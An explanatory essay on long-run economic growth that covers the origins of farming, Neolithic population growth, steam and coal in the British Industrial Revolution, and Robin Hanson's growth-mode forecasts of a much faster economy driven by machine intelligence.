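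Bowles later asked how farming could start at all. Foragers knew that plants grow from seeds, and tens of thousands of groups were free to experiment, yet farming arose independently perhaps a dozen times at most. In *The Neolithic Agricultural Revolution and the Origins of Private Property* (2019), Bowles and Choi reject the familiar explanations that population growth or a worsening climate forced people to farm. In the Levant, farming followed almost eight centuries of stable or falling population, and the climate was becoming warmer and steadier, which made farming easier.

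They think the main obstacle was property. Mobile foragers typically shared large catches and let all members use the group's territory. Someone who cleared a field and waited months for a crop would have had to share the harvest with people who had done none of the work. Anthropologists have recorded people demanding a share of would-be farmers' crops and animals among the !Kung in Botswana and the Batek in Malaysia. One person could not solve the problem by declaring a field private, because ownership is of little use unless most neighbours respect it.

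Bowles and Choi model this with a version of the biologist John Maynard Smith's Hawk-Dove-Bourgeois game. Hawks fight for everything and Doves give way. A Bourgeois player defends what he possesses and leaves other people's possessions alone. If everyone plays Bourgeois and can see who possesses what, nobody fights, and a person who switches to another strategy does worse. If possession is unclear, people fight over the same things and the arrangement can break down. Wild animals and scattered plants are hard to possess, while fields, herds and grain stores are much easier. Farming therefore makes property easier to maintain, and property makes farming worth the effort, but a group has to adopt both at about the same time.

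The foragers most likely to make this double change had already settled in rich places and recognised some ownership of houses and stores. Farming could then have taken hold because it reduced quarrels, even if it produced no more food per hour of work. The model fits the rarity of independent origins of farming well, since it makes such a change very unlikely in any one group. The evidence for property is thinner. Archaeologists have found private storage and signs of family plots at early farming sites, but customs of ownership left few traces before writing.

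### Did farming make populations grow faster?

If farming spread because farmers had more surviving children, populations should have grown faster after it arrived. Archaeologists call this acceleration the Neolithic demographic transition. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) found no lasting sign of it. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bone and other material that archaeologists can date, so the number of radiocarbon dates from each period roughly indicates how many people were alive. The paper combined the probable ages of 7,900 samples from Wyoming and Colorado and corrected for the loss of older material over time.

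Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the foraging population in one region grew by an average of 0.041% a year. Early farming societies in Europe grew at a similar rate. At 0.04%, a population doubles in about 1,700 years, close to the doubling time of world output before AD 1 in De Long's series. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming did not raise the long-run rate of population growth, and that the global climate or human biology probably controlled it.

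They checked their result against HYDE's world population estimates, which they considered completely independent. Those estimates don't use radiocarbon dates, but they closely follow McEvedy and Jones's guesses, so the agreement is weaker support than it appears. In Wyoming and Colorado, the number of radiocarbon dates levelled off and then fell between 6,000 and 3,000 years ago, so equal growth rates in one period don't mean that foragers could have become as numerous as farmers.

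In a growing population, children make up a larger share of the living and therefore of the dead. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) calculated the proportion of skeletons aged 5 to 19 in 101 cemeteries, leaving out children under five. The median was 16% before farming and 27% after it. The share rose for about 720 years after farming reached each area, which points to higher fertility, although few cemeteries survive from before farming. The paper also analysed 8,023 radiocarbon dates and found rapid population growth after farming arrived, followed within centuries by a general decline.

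Other regions had similar population booms. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models of radiocarbon dates* (Crema and Shoda, 2021) estimates that the population of Kyushu, in southern Japan, grew by 0.2% to 0.3% a year after irrigated rice was introduced, compared with roughly zero before. The increase began around 700 BC, probably a century or two after the first rice, and migrants from Korea may account for part of it. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) finds that the population of the central Mediterranean rose from about 8,100 years ago, when farming arrived, to a peak about 7,500 years ago. It also cites a genetic study estimating that population growth became five times faster after farming began in Europe, south-east Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.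 Zahid and colleagues cite other genetic work in which the expansion came before farming, so the genetic evidence is not conclusive.

Local booms are compatible with slow long-run growth. Six centuries of growth at 0.25% a year would multiply a population about 4.5 times. If the population then fluctuated for some 3,100 years with no net gain, its growth over the whole period would average 0.04% a year. A line fitted to several thousand years of dates would show only that average rate, not the early boom.

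Researchers also disagree about what the radiocarbon dates measure. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, point out that recent foraging populations have often grown by 1% to 3% a year. At such rates, 100 people would have become billions in less than 2,000 years, so earlier populations must have repeatedly grown and crashed. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a population with cycles of 50 to 100 years and drew 5,000 artificial radiocarbon dates from it. The dates followed the long-run average population, which in the simulation depended on how much food the environment provided, but did not reveal the cycles.

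If this is right, the growth of 0.041% in Wyoming and Colorado may mainly reflect an environment that could support more and more foragers. Europe's farming population could have grown at the same average rate because farmers were producing more food from the land. The criticism does most damage to another calculation by Zahid and colleagues, who estimated that growth of 0.04% required 4.11 births per woman and that 4.15 births would have doubled it. They inferred that births and deaths must have stayed very closely balanced for thousands of years. Tallavaara and Jørgensen would instead expect large swings that cancelled out.

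This criticism applies less to the evidence for booms after farming, because the booms lasted for centuries and radiocarbon dates can sometimes reveal changes as short as 100 to 200 years. Crema and Shoda warn, however, that small samples and the conversion of radiocarbon ages into calendar years can create false peaks, even matching ones on different continents. The cemetery evidence is important because it relies on skeletons' ages at death, which don't share those errors. Together, the radiocarbon and cemetery evidence makes a temporary rise in growth after farming fairly likely in Europe, but the evidence for a permanently higher rate is much weaker.

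### In what sense was farming a productivity revolution?

Suppose a territory supports 100 foragers but could feed 1,000 farmers. If each farmer works as many hours as a forager and produces 63% as much food per hour, total output rises 6.3 times while output per hour falls by 37%. The tenfold increase in population is only an illustration, but it shows how farming could greatly raise total output without making work more productive. Foraging produced more food per hour, but only for a much smaller population, because the land could not have fed 1,000 foragers.

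Domesticating plants therefore first raised output per hectare, and total output rose greatly only as the population grew. In this example, the population would take about 920 years to grow tenfold at 0.25% a year and nearly 5,800 years at 0.04%. Output per hour improved later and gradually, as people bred better crops. In Bowles's figures, the yield of grain per unit of seed rose at least fourfold over the past seven centuries alone. Robin Hanson's farming era covers several thousand years of growth in world output, so it is compatible with the first farmers producing no more per hour than foragers.

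How fast the Agricultural Revolution appears depends on what one measures. A single crop might have been domesticated within a human lifetime under ideal conditions, but in the Fertile Crescent domestication took well over a thousand years. Where farming set off a population boom, population growth could speed up within a century or two and stay high for several more. The effect on world output took thousands of years to become large, and food produced per hour of work probably fell at first.

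## How much of industrial growth came from steam?

Steam engines added very little to British growth during the decades usually called the Industrial Revolution. On the standard estimates, their contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, about a century after James Watt patented his improved engine, and was still below half a percentage point a year. These estimates leave out some of what steam may have made possible, and some historians argue that coal mattered far more than the engines that burned it.

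### From Newcomen's pump to high pressure

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water then condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, pulling a rocking beam that worked the pump. Each jet of water also cooled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to heat it again. According to Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), early engines burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (an hour of work at one horsepower), and their operators made small improvements that cut this to 30. Such engines were practical only at coal mines, where they could burn fragments too small to sell.

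Watt's engine, which he patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder stayed hot. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts 2004) puts its coal use at 12.5 pounds per horsepower-hour. Higher-pressure engines needed about 5 pounds in the mid-19th century and 2 pounds in the early 20th.

The working paper that preceded the article, also called *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003), gives these numbers as pounds per horsepower per year, which must be a misprint for pounds per horsepower per hour. Thirty pounds of coal contain roughly 410 megajoules of heat, and one horsepower-hour is 2.7 megajoules of work, so even a perfectly efficient one-horsepower engine would burn a year's supply in about 150 hours. Using the hourly unit, Newcomen's engine turned less than 1% of the heat in the coal into work, Watt's turned 1.6%, and the best later engines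 turned about 10%.

| Year | Cost of one steam horsepower for a year | Steam power in Britain (horsepower) | Water power in Britain (horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | £33.5 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | £20.4 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | £20.4 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| 1870 | £8.0 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | £4.0 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 |

The costs cover fuel, labour, interest and wear, in the prices of the time. The first is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the others are for a textile mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap.

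The cost of steam power did not fall between 1800 and 1830. Most of the technical progress in those years took place in the tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was very expensive and engineers experimented with high-pressure steam to save it. By the early 1830s they were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year, but Cornish engines made up only 5% to 10% of Britain's steam horsepower. Mill owners in Lancashire had good reasons not to copy the Cornish design. Their coal was cheap, they needed reliable power, and the design would have increased their fixed costs. High pressure became worthwhile in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into high pressure after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why it saved fuel.

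Steam did not catch up with water power until 1830 in Britain and the 1860s in the United States. As late as 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of Britain's steam power, while farms used hardly any. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo. In 1870 they could sail profitably for only about 3,500 miles, and they could not do so from Britain to the Far East until the 1890s.

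### What steam added to growth each year

Growth accounting splits measured growth into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity. Crafts used it to estimate how much steam added to the growth of output per worker. For engines in mines and factories, his calculation amounts to

*s* × *k* + *S* / *n*.

The first term is the effect of giving each worker more steam power, where *s* is the share of national income that goes to owners of steam engines as a return on capital, and *k* is the yearly growth of steam horsepower per worker. The second term is the effect of better engines. *S* is the "social saving", which is how much more the power used at the end of a period would have cost at the price from the beginning, as a percentage of national output. Dividing *S* by the number of years, *n*, gives a yearly contribution.

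Between 1870 and 1910, *s* was 2.2% and *k* was 3.9%, so the first term is about 0.09 percentage points. The yearly cost of a horsepower, adjusted for inflation, fell from £7.9 to £4.0. Multiplying the difference by 9.659 million horsepower gives a saving of £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over 40 years, this is 0.05 points a year, which brings the total to 0.14.

Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships. The table gives the contributions in percentage points a year.

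| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The working paper has lower totals for the last two periods, 0.38 and 0.21, because it leaves out steamships. Railways contributed more than factory engines until 1870. By 1855, the capital invested in railways was worth 30% of a year's national output.

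Crafts reasonably concludes that steam never dominated British growth. But output per worker grew slowly by modern standards, so a few tenths of a percentage point a year could still be a large share of that growth. His figures for the whole economy imply that output per worker grew by about 0.4% a year between 1780 and 1831 and by about 1.15% between 1831 and 1873. Steam therefore supplied around a twentieth of the growth in the earlier period, and about a third when its contribution was at its peak.

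### Why so much horsepower added so little

Steam horsepower in Britain rose by a factor of about 1,930 (3.3 orders of magnitude) between 1760 and 1907. Adding up Crafts's estimates of steam's yearly contribution to growth in output per worker suggests that steam raised output per worker by only about 29% (0.11 orders of magnitude) between 1760 and 1910.

The two figures are compatible because growth accounting weights each input by its share of income. From 1760 to 1800, steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3% a year, but steam engines earned only 0.1% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to growth of 0.004 percentage points a year. The income share was small at first because there were few engines, and it stayed fairly small later because engines became cheaper as they became common. At £4.0 per horsepower a year, 9.66 million horsepower cost less than £39 million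 a year, or about 2% of national output.

Steam's low starting point also exaggerates the change. Britain had far more water power than steam power in 1760, and total power from steam, water and wind rose only 116-fold (2.1 orders of magnitude) by 1907. Rapid growth in the quantity of a new input is therefore weak evidence of its effect on output, unless we also know its share of the economy's income.

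Crafts estimates that Watt's engine had its main effect on productivity after about 80 years, a delay twice as long as for electricity in the United States. He attributes the delay mainly to the time people needed to discover what steam could do when science and engineering were still primitive.

### What growth accounting leaves out

Growth accounting measures how much the engines people built contributed to growth, but not how much slower growth would have been without them, because the money might have gone into something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that only the productivity part should count, since other investments would have earned a normal return too. By that standard, steam's contribution falls to about 0.21 percentage points a year in 1850–1870 and 0.16 in 1870–1910, roughly half of the totals above. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*,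 suggests that many economists would choose an answer between the two methods.

He also cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower without Watt's engine. The economy was growing by 1.7% a year at the time, so it grew by that much in about three weeks.

These figures exclude spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries but that its owners did not receive as income. Spillovers were probably small before 1850. The famous textile machines first ran on other kinds of power, and canals had allowed Birmingham and Manchester to become industrial centres before the railways came. After 1850, spillovers may have been much larger. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power and used less fuel, and it may have encouraged larger factories and denser industrial cities.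 Steamships lowered the cost of trade, so countries could specialise more. Crafts expects that including spillovers would strengthen his conclusion that steam's main effect came late. Including them could also make the estimated effect considerably larger, but nobody has measured by how much.

Another limit of the social saving is that, for factory engines, it compares newer engines with older ones, not with a world without steam. British water wheels did not supply much more than 230,000 horsepower in any year of Crafts's table, so replacing several million steam horsepower with water would have been extremely expensive, if it was possible. But people would have used much less power at such a high price, so multiplying that price by the actual quantity would exaggerate the loss. The method works best for modest changes in cost and is much less suited to estimating what would have happened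 without steam or coal.

### When did British productivity start to grow?

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity in England from 1250 to 1870 by comparing wages with population. When the amount of land is fixed, each additional worker adds less than the one before, so wages fall as the population rises. In the simplest version of their model,

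*w* = *c* + *a* − *αl*,

where *w*, *a* and *l* are the logarithms of the real wage, productivity and the number of workers, and *c* is a constant. The number *α* measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. The Black Death is useful here because it killed a large part of the population for reasons that had little to do with the economy. From the change in wages and population between the 1340s and the 1360s, Bouscasse and colleagues calculated an *α* of 0.70. If wages later rose above the level that this equation predicts for a given population, productivity must have increased.

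Plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity was about the same as it had been more than three centuries earlier. After that, wages began to rise above the level that had previously gone with a given population size.

The full model also includes capital and the response of population growth to income. In this version, productivity growth was zero before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860. Productivity would take 350 years to double at 2% per decade and about 140 years at 5%. The estimates are also consistent with very slow growth before 1600, at around 0.4% per decade.

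On this dating, productivity started to grow more than a century before Newcomen's engine and about 170 years before Watt's patent, so steam cannot have started the process. But the exact date is uncertain. The simplest version of the model gives a probability of 59% that the change came before 1640 and 73% that it came before 1680. The date of the second change, 1810, is assumed. The model estimates how much growth changed in that year, not whether another year would fit better.

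The rates also depend on the data and the version of the model. A 2023 draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* had productivity growing by 3% per decade from 1600 to 1760 and by 6% after 1770. The published model gives 2% and 5%, or 3% and 6% if people worked more days each year, as some historians believe. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows English productivity no higher in the mid-19th century than in the 15th. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the difference to data and methods, and point out that Clark found some of the swings in his series inexplicable.

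Total output accelerated more than productivity did. In the figures Crafts uses, British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780, by 1.7% from 1780 to 1831 and by 2.4% from 1831 to 1873. Growth became four times faster in about 80 years, measured from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, and the doubling time of output fell from 116 years to 29. Most of the increase came from more workers and more capital. In a Malthusian economy, a shortage of land should have limited growth of that kind.

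### Coal and the limits of land

The historian E. A. Wrigley argues that coal removed the limit that land had placed on growth. In an article for VoxEU, he explains that Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all expected growth to stop because land supplied food and nearly all raw materials, including wool, timber and charcoal for smelting iron. Almost all energy came from plants too, since people and animals ate them and households burned wood. Plants capture less than 0.5% of the energy in sunlight, so a country with a fixed amount of land could produce only so much. Wrigley calculates that making the mid-19th century's iron with charcoal would have required covering all of Britain with trees.

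Coal gave people access to energy that plants had stored over millions of years. At first people could use it only for heat, in place of wood. The steam engine then turned heat into motion, so coal could also do the work of muscles.

| Decade | Coal (petajoules a year) | All other energy (petajoules a year) | Coal's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1561–1570 | 7 | 58 | 11% |
| 1700–1709 | 84 | 85 | 50% |
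| 1800–1809 | 409 | 108 | 79% |
| 1850–1859 | 1,689 | 146 | 92% |

These are Wrigley's figures for England and Wales, and include the energy in the food people ate. Total energy use rose about 28-fold over the three centuries, while energy from sources other than coal rose only 2.5-fold. The population grew more than fivefold. Without coal, and with the same energy from other sources, the average person would have had less than half as much energy in the 1850s as in the 1560s.

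Land rents offer some independent support. England's workforce and capital stock grew very fast after 1760. More people competing for the same land should have driven rents up sharply, but rents rose only modestly. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that production had come to depend less on land. They estimate that 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54% in 1760, but by only 0.29% in 1860. If labour and capital both doubled while land stayed the same, output per worker would fall by 31% under the first figure and by 18% under the second. Population growth therefore held down incomes much less in 1860 than in 1760.

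Estimated productivity growth depends on whether the model allows the importance of land to fall. To explain why wages rose in the early 19th century despite the larger population, productivity has to grow by 16% per decade if land's importance is held constant, but only 5% if it can fall. Bouscasse and colleagues regard the choice partly as a matter of how much detail to include, since a simpler model would count land's declining importance as productivity growth.

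They name the coal-burning steam engine as the main reason for the change, but their model does not include coal or engines. Anything that let England manage with less of its own land, such as imported food and cotton, would have had a similar effect on rents. Steam engines were also rare when the change began. If Britain's 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800 had run for 4,000 hours a year and burned coal at the rate of Watt's engine, it would have used about 800,000 tonnes, or roughly 6% of the coal consumed in England and Wales. With Newcomen's engines, the share would have been about 14%.

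Most coal in 1800 was still used for heat rather than steam power. According to Soft Machines' *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*, coal overtook firewood in the early 17th century, long before steam engines existed, and its use grew by about 1.7% a year between 1560 and 1800. The evidence that coal was important is therefore stronger than the evidence that steam was, at least until the mid-19th century.

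Gregory Clark and David Jacks doubt that coal was so important. In *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, they examined more than 200 leases from the coalfields of north-east England. Mining companies paid landowners only about 10% of the pithead price of coal on average. If coal had been hard to obtain without new technology, the owners of shallow seams would have known that their coal would soon be worth much more, and would have charged high rents or left it in the ground. In a simulation where mining costs rise steeply, rents in the 1740s come to 42% of the price at Newcastle, about ten times what companies actually paid.

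Some landowners even received money for not mining. A group of coal producers paid £300 a year to keep St Anthony's colliery, near the river Tyne, closed from 1734 to 1776. Clark and Jacks conclude that there was plenty of coal at little extra cost, and that output could have expanded at any time before 1760 if people had wanted more. Output grew because population and incomes rose, transport became cheaper, taxes fell and ironmaking developed. They therefore think owning coal reserves added very little to English incomes.

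The leases are good evidence that coal was abundant, but weaker evidence of how much worse off England would have been without it. A low rent means that one more seam was worth little when there were many others, but all of them together could still have been worth a lot, just as water can be cheap in a city that could not do without it. The loss depends on what other fuels would have cost at the same scale. Clark and Jacks collected prices for wood and other fuels, but these come from a country that already had plenty of coal, so they only partly show what those fuels would have cost without it.

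*The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* argues that Crafts's small estimates and Wrigley's large claim do not conflict in principle, because a technology can make faster growth possible long before it adds much to growth itself. Crafts measured what steam added each year, while Wrigley asks why growth did not stop as earlier growth had. Removing a future limit on growth adds nothing to output until the economy would otherwise have reached that limit.

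### Was knowledge the deeper cause?

Neither steam nor the falling importance of land explains why productivity began to rise around 1600. The economic historian Joel Mokyr looks for the cause in what he calls useful knowledge, which is what people know about nature and how to use it. In his account, educated Europeans came to believe that people could improve their lives through science and rational thought. Craftsmen and scholars learned from each other, and each invention made others easier to find. Mokyr gave coal a much smaller role. Clark and Jacks quote his view that coal output soared mainly because people used more labour and other inputs, rather than new techniques.

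The history of the machines fits this account fairly well. Inventors mechanised spinning before steam power reached the mills, so they were not simply responding to a new source of power. The steam engine became steadily more efficient as engineers experimented and physicists came to understand heat. The timing is also about right for a change that began around 1600, because printing spread across Europe after 1450 and literacy in England rose greatly in the 16th and 17th centuries.

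However, a change in culture is hard to date. Bouscasse and colleagues think the timing fits their estimates reasonably well, but note that cultural theories do not clearly predict when growth should have begun. Many other changes happened in the same period, including the Reformation, the growth of overseas trade and the sale of monastery lands. Their estimates are stronger evidence against the theory that growth began with the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament and property rights, because productivity had already risen by about a third between 1600 and 1680.

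The historian Robert Allen gives more weight to prices. He argues that high wages and cheap coal made it unusually profitable in Britain to invent machines that saved labour and burned coal. Newcomen's early steam engine, for example, was profitable only where fuel cost almost nothing. The same logic applies to Cornwall, where coal was expensive and engineers worked hardest to save it. Prices can explain which machines people found worth building, but people also had to know enough to build them, so Allen's argument complements Mokyr's more than it refutes it.

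Knowledge and trade had supported long periods of growth before, including in Song China and the Dutch golden age, but those periods eventually ended. Coal spread too gradually, and steam came too late, to explain well why English productivity began to rise. They explain much better why British growth continued and accelerated in the 19th century, when the population was larger than Britain's land could have supported by earlier methods.

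## Do past growth eras predict a faster one?

World output grew faster after farming spread, and much faster again after industrialisation. If the two speed-ups were similar in size, they might indicate how fast the economy would grow after another one. Robin Hanson developed this idea in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which he revised until December 2000. According to Open Philanthropy, he was the first to examine economic output, rather than population, over such a long period. In the May 2000 version, he concluded that the world would likely see a dramatic change within a century, perhaps to an economy that doubles every two weeks.

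### World output as a combination of growth modes

A growth mode is an era in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate. For dates from 10,000 BC onwards, Hanson used the version of De Long's output series that allows for new goods. For earlier dates, he used genetic and other estimates of about 10,000 human ancestors two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points.

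He then treated the economy as an old part and a new part, each growing at its own constant rate. If *x* is the size of the old part and *y* the size of the new one, total output is

C(*x*, *y*, *a*) = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

The power *a* determines how sharp the transition is. If *a* is 1, total output is the sum of the two parts. If *a* is very large, total output is almost equal to the larger part, so growth switches abruptly to the new rate when *y* overtakes *x*. If *a* is a little above 0, growth starts to speed up long before *y* overtakes *x* and is still speeding up long afterwards.

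This happens because the growth rate of total output is a weighted average of the two parts' growth rates, with a weight of *y*^*a* / (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*) on the new part. If the new part is a hundredth the size of the old one, its weight is about 1% when *a* is 1, 0.002% when *a* is 2.4, and 39% when *a* is 0.094. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. He added a third mode by applying the formula again, combining that mode with the result for the first two.

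| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest part | Speed-up over the previous mode | Power *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains, for comparison | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 152 times | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times | 0.094 |

"Hunting" here covers all foraging. The row for brains shows how fast the largest animal brains grew, which Hanson admits is not obviously growth in output.

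The old and new parts mostly replace each other if the power is above 1, and support each other if it is below 1. Hanson finds both results plausible. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas better farming released workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with better technology.

The last row of the table looks odd because world output has never doubled in 6.3 years and industry overtook farming long before 2020. When a reader raised both points on a mailing list, Hanson replied in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000) that the transition was only about half complete. Growth was therefore about half its eventual rate, which fits the doubling time of roughly 15 years in his data. He later conceded that much of today's non-farming economy would have to count as part of the old mode, so the names "farming" and "industry" can't be taken literally.

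With the fitted values, the weight on industry takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with about 2,400 years for farming. Hanson still calls the farming transition sharper, because 2,400 years is less than three doubling times for a farming economy, while 430 years is 68 doubling times at industry's eventual rate.

### From 6.3 years to two weeks

Hanson predicted the next mode by assuming it would speed up growth by as much as one of the earlier modes did. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing this by 246, the speed-up from hunting to farming, gives 1.3 weeks. Dividing it by 144, the speed-up from farming to industry, gives 2.3 weeks. The speed-up from brains to hunting gives a result in between. At a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, output would multiply nearly seven million times in a year.

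Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate", but the precision depends on the formula. He also fitted the same data by simply adding the modes together, which required four of them, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. The two versions have the same number of adjustable values and similar average errors (1.8% with four modes and 1.7% with three), but their forecasts are very different.

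| Earlier speed-up | Next doubling time with three modes | Next doubling time with four modes added together |
|---|---|---|
| Brains to hunting | 2.1 weeks | 0.1 years |
| Hunting to farming | 1.3 weeks | 0.05 years |
| Farming to industry | 2.3 weeks | – |
| Farming to the 58-year mode | – | 1 year |
| The 58-year mode to industry | – | 4 years |

Hanson labelled the 58-year mode with two question marks. He could not identify it with any kind of economy, and thought it probably appeared only because a simple sum cannot produce a slow transition, so he preferred the version with three modes. But the two longest forecasts in the table depend on the 58-year mode, so the range is wide mainly because the Industrial Revolution can be counted as one large speed-up or two smaller ones. If the doubling time fell directly from 860 years to 15, growth sped up 57-fold, and repeating that would give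 a doubling time of about three months.

The arrival date is even less certain. Hanson assumed that output doubles a similar number of times in each mode before the next one takes over. In the three-mode version, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting and 7.6 times under farming, and it had already doubled more than 9.2 times under industry. A new mode should therefore have arrived in 1976 or 1996. The four-mode version gives 1963, 2032 or 2066. If industry lasts for as many doublings as the growth of brains did, the dates are 2072 and 2162.

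He then tried counting only the doublings of a mode's own part of the economy, starting when that part became the largest. Industry reaches that point only in 2020, so the dates become 2067, 2075 and, by comparison with brains, 2120. This moves the two missed dates about 80 to 90 years later without any new data. The missed dates don't rule out another transition, since two or three past modes give little evidence of how much their lengths vary, but they do make the remaining dates less credible.

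Hanson's forecasts also changed over the years.

| Year | Next doubling time | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | One month to four years | Within about 50 years |
| May 2000 | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the preferred version | Within a century |
| December 2000 | "Days, not years" | Within a century |
| 2004 | 7 to 16 days | Within about 70 years |
| 2008 | A week to a month | Overdue, or by about 2075 |

The 1998 forecast comes from Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short announcement of his first draft. By December 2000, Hanson was forecasting a change at least as fast, but with less confidence. In the abstract, he now writes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode. In May he had written that the world "will likely see" a dramatic change, but he changed this to "could see" in the later version, which Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*.

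Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, forecasts an economy that doubles every week to month. But its stated assumptions, a current doubling time of 15 years and a 60- to 250-fold speedup, give a range of three weeks to three months. The published range seems to rely on a faster doubling time of about six years, which the article does not mention. Hanson complained that the published opening was bolder than his last draft. He had written that the next economy "may follow" a change as dramatic as the earlier two, and the magazine printed that he expected a more dramatic one.

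### How a small sector could take over

Parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole. They normally slow down as they become large, because they depend on the rest of the economy for customers, workers and materials. Hanson thinks that, very rarely, a fast-growing activity changes the rest of the economy so much that total output starts to grow as fast as that activity. A new growth mode could therefore exist for a long time before it visibly affected world growth.

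If so, the beginnings of industry should be something that was already doubling every 6 to 15 years before the economy was. Hanson suggests this was science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. The number of engineers in the United States has doubled every 10 years, and the number of important discoveries every 20. He considers this weak evidence because broader measures of science grow faster than narrow ones, so one can choose a measure that matches the predicted rate.

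He also needed to explain why a faster mode had not started earlier. A faster mode may require an economy of a certain size or density. Farming may have been impractical until there were enough foragers, and industry until there were enough farmers. Or each attempt to start a faster mode may have a small chance of success, and a larger economy makes more attempts.

Hanson later argued that machine intelligence was the most likely source of the next mode. His essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Hal Finney (2004) reposted to a mailing list, points out that about 70% of world income pays for human labour and only a small part for land and energy, so even very cheap energy would save little. Machines have so far mostly made workers more productive at tasks that machines could not do, so economic growth has remained tied to slow population growth. Machines that could do almost every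 task would remove this limit, because factories could build them as fast as the economy needed.

The 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum adds that a small improvement in machines could have a large effect if many jobs are about equally hard to automate, since machines would become able to do all of them at nearly the same time. The article considers this most likely if engineers copy human brains into computers, because the copies would be about as good as people at most tasks. Building workers instead of raising and educating them could by itself double or quadruple growth. Growth could then speed up further as computing became cheaper and a growing computer industry paid for more research. None of this requires machines to become more intelligent than people.

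Hanson's formal model of machine intelligence gives much slower growth than his historical extrapolation. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, he describes the model's estimates as conservative, and they include the 45% annual growth that the Council of Economic Advisers lists. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, this is ten times the growth rate without such machines, whereas the historical pattern would require a speed-up of 144 times or more. Hanson has said that other simple models allow a doubling time of a week or less, so machine intelligence could explain an economy that doubles every two weeks, but the result depends on the model's assumptions.

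In another essay, Hanson had concluded that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even very widely useful technologies such as the computer, and that no single technology was likely to start very fast growth quickly. Finney also asked how this fitted with the prediction that brain copies or some other computer technology could do so. Hanson's point about labour costs partly answers this, because a machine that replaces workers affects every industry, but it does not show that firms would adopt such machines quickly.

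### How well do the modes fit the past?

Hanson tested his method by fitting both versions only to data up to 1900 and predicting the next century. The four-mode version predicted a 35-fold rise in output, close to the actual 37-fold rise. The three-mode version, which he prefers, predicted a 22-fold rise because it put the transition around 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly changed, so Hanson concluded that the method is better at predicting speed than timing.

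This is a useful test of how well the model describes an acceleration that has already begun, because industrial growth was well under way by 1900. Predicting a growth mode that does not yet exist is much harder, and the best historical comparison is a forecast from before industrialisation. Dividing farming's doubling time of 909 years by each of the two earlier speed-ups would have given 3.7 or 6.0 years. That forecast would have correctly predicted a huge acceleration, and it would have been much better than assuming no change. But three centuries later, world output has still never doubled that fast.

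The years from 2000 to 2020 provide another test. Under the fitted values for three modes, growth should have been about 5% a year in 2000 and still rising, so output would have nearly tripled by 2020. In conventional statistics, it only about doubled. Those statistics omit some of the value of new goods, which Hanson's data include, but adding it at the rate De Long assumed for the past two centuries would raise output in 2020 to only about 2.3 times its 2000 level. Even a constant doubling time of 15 years would have raised it to 2.5 times that level.

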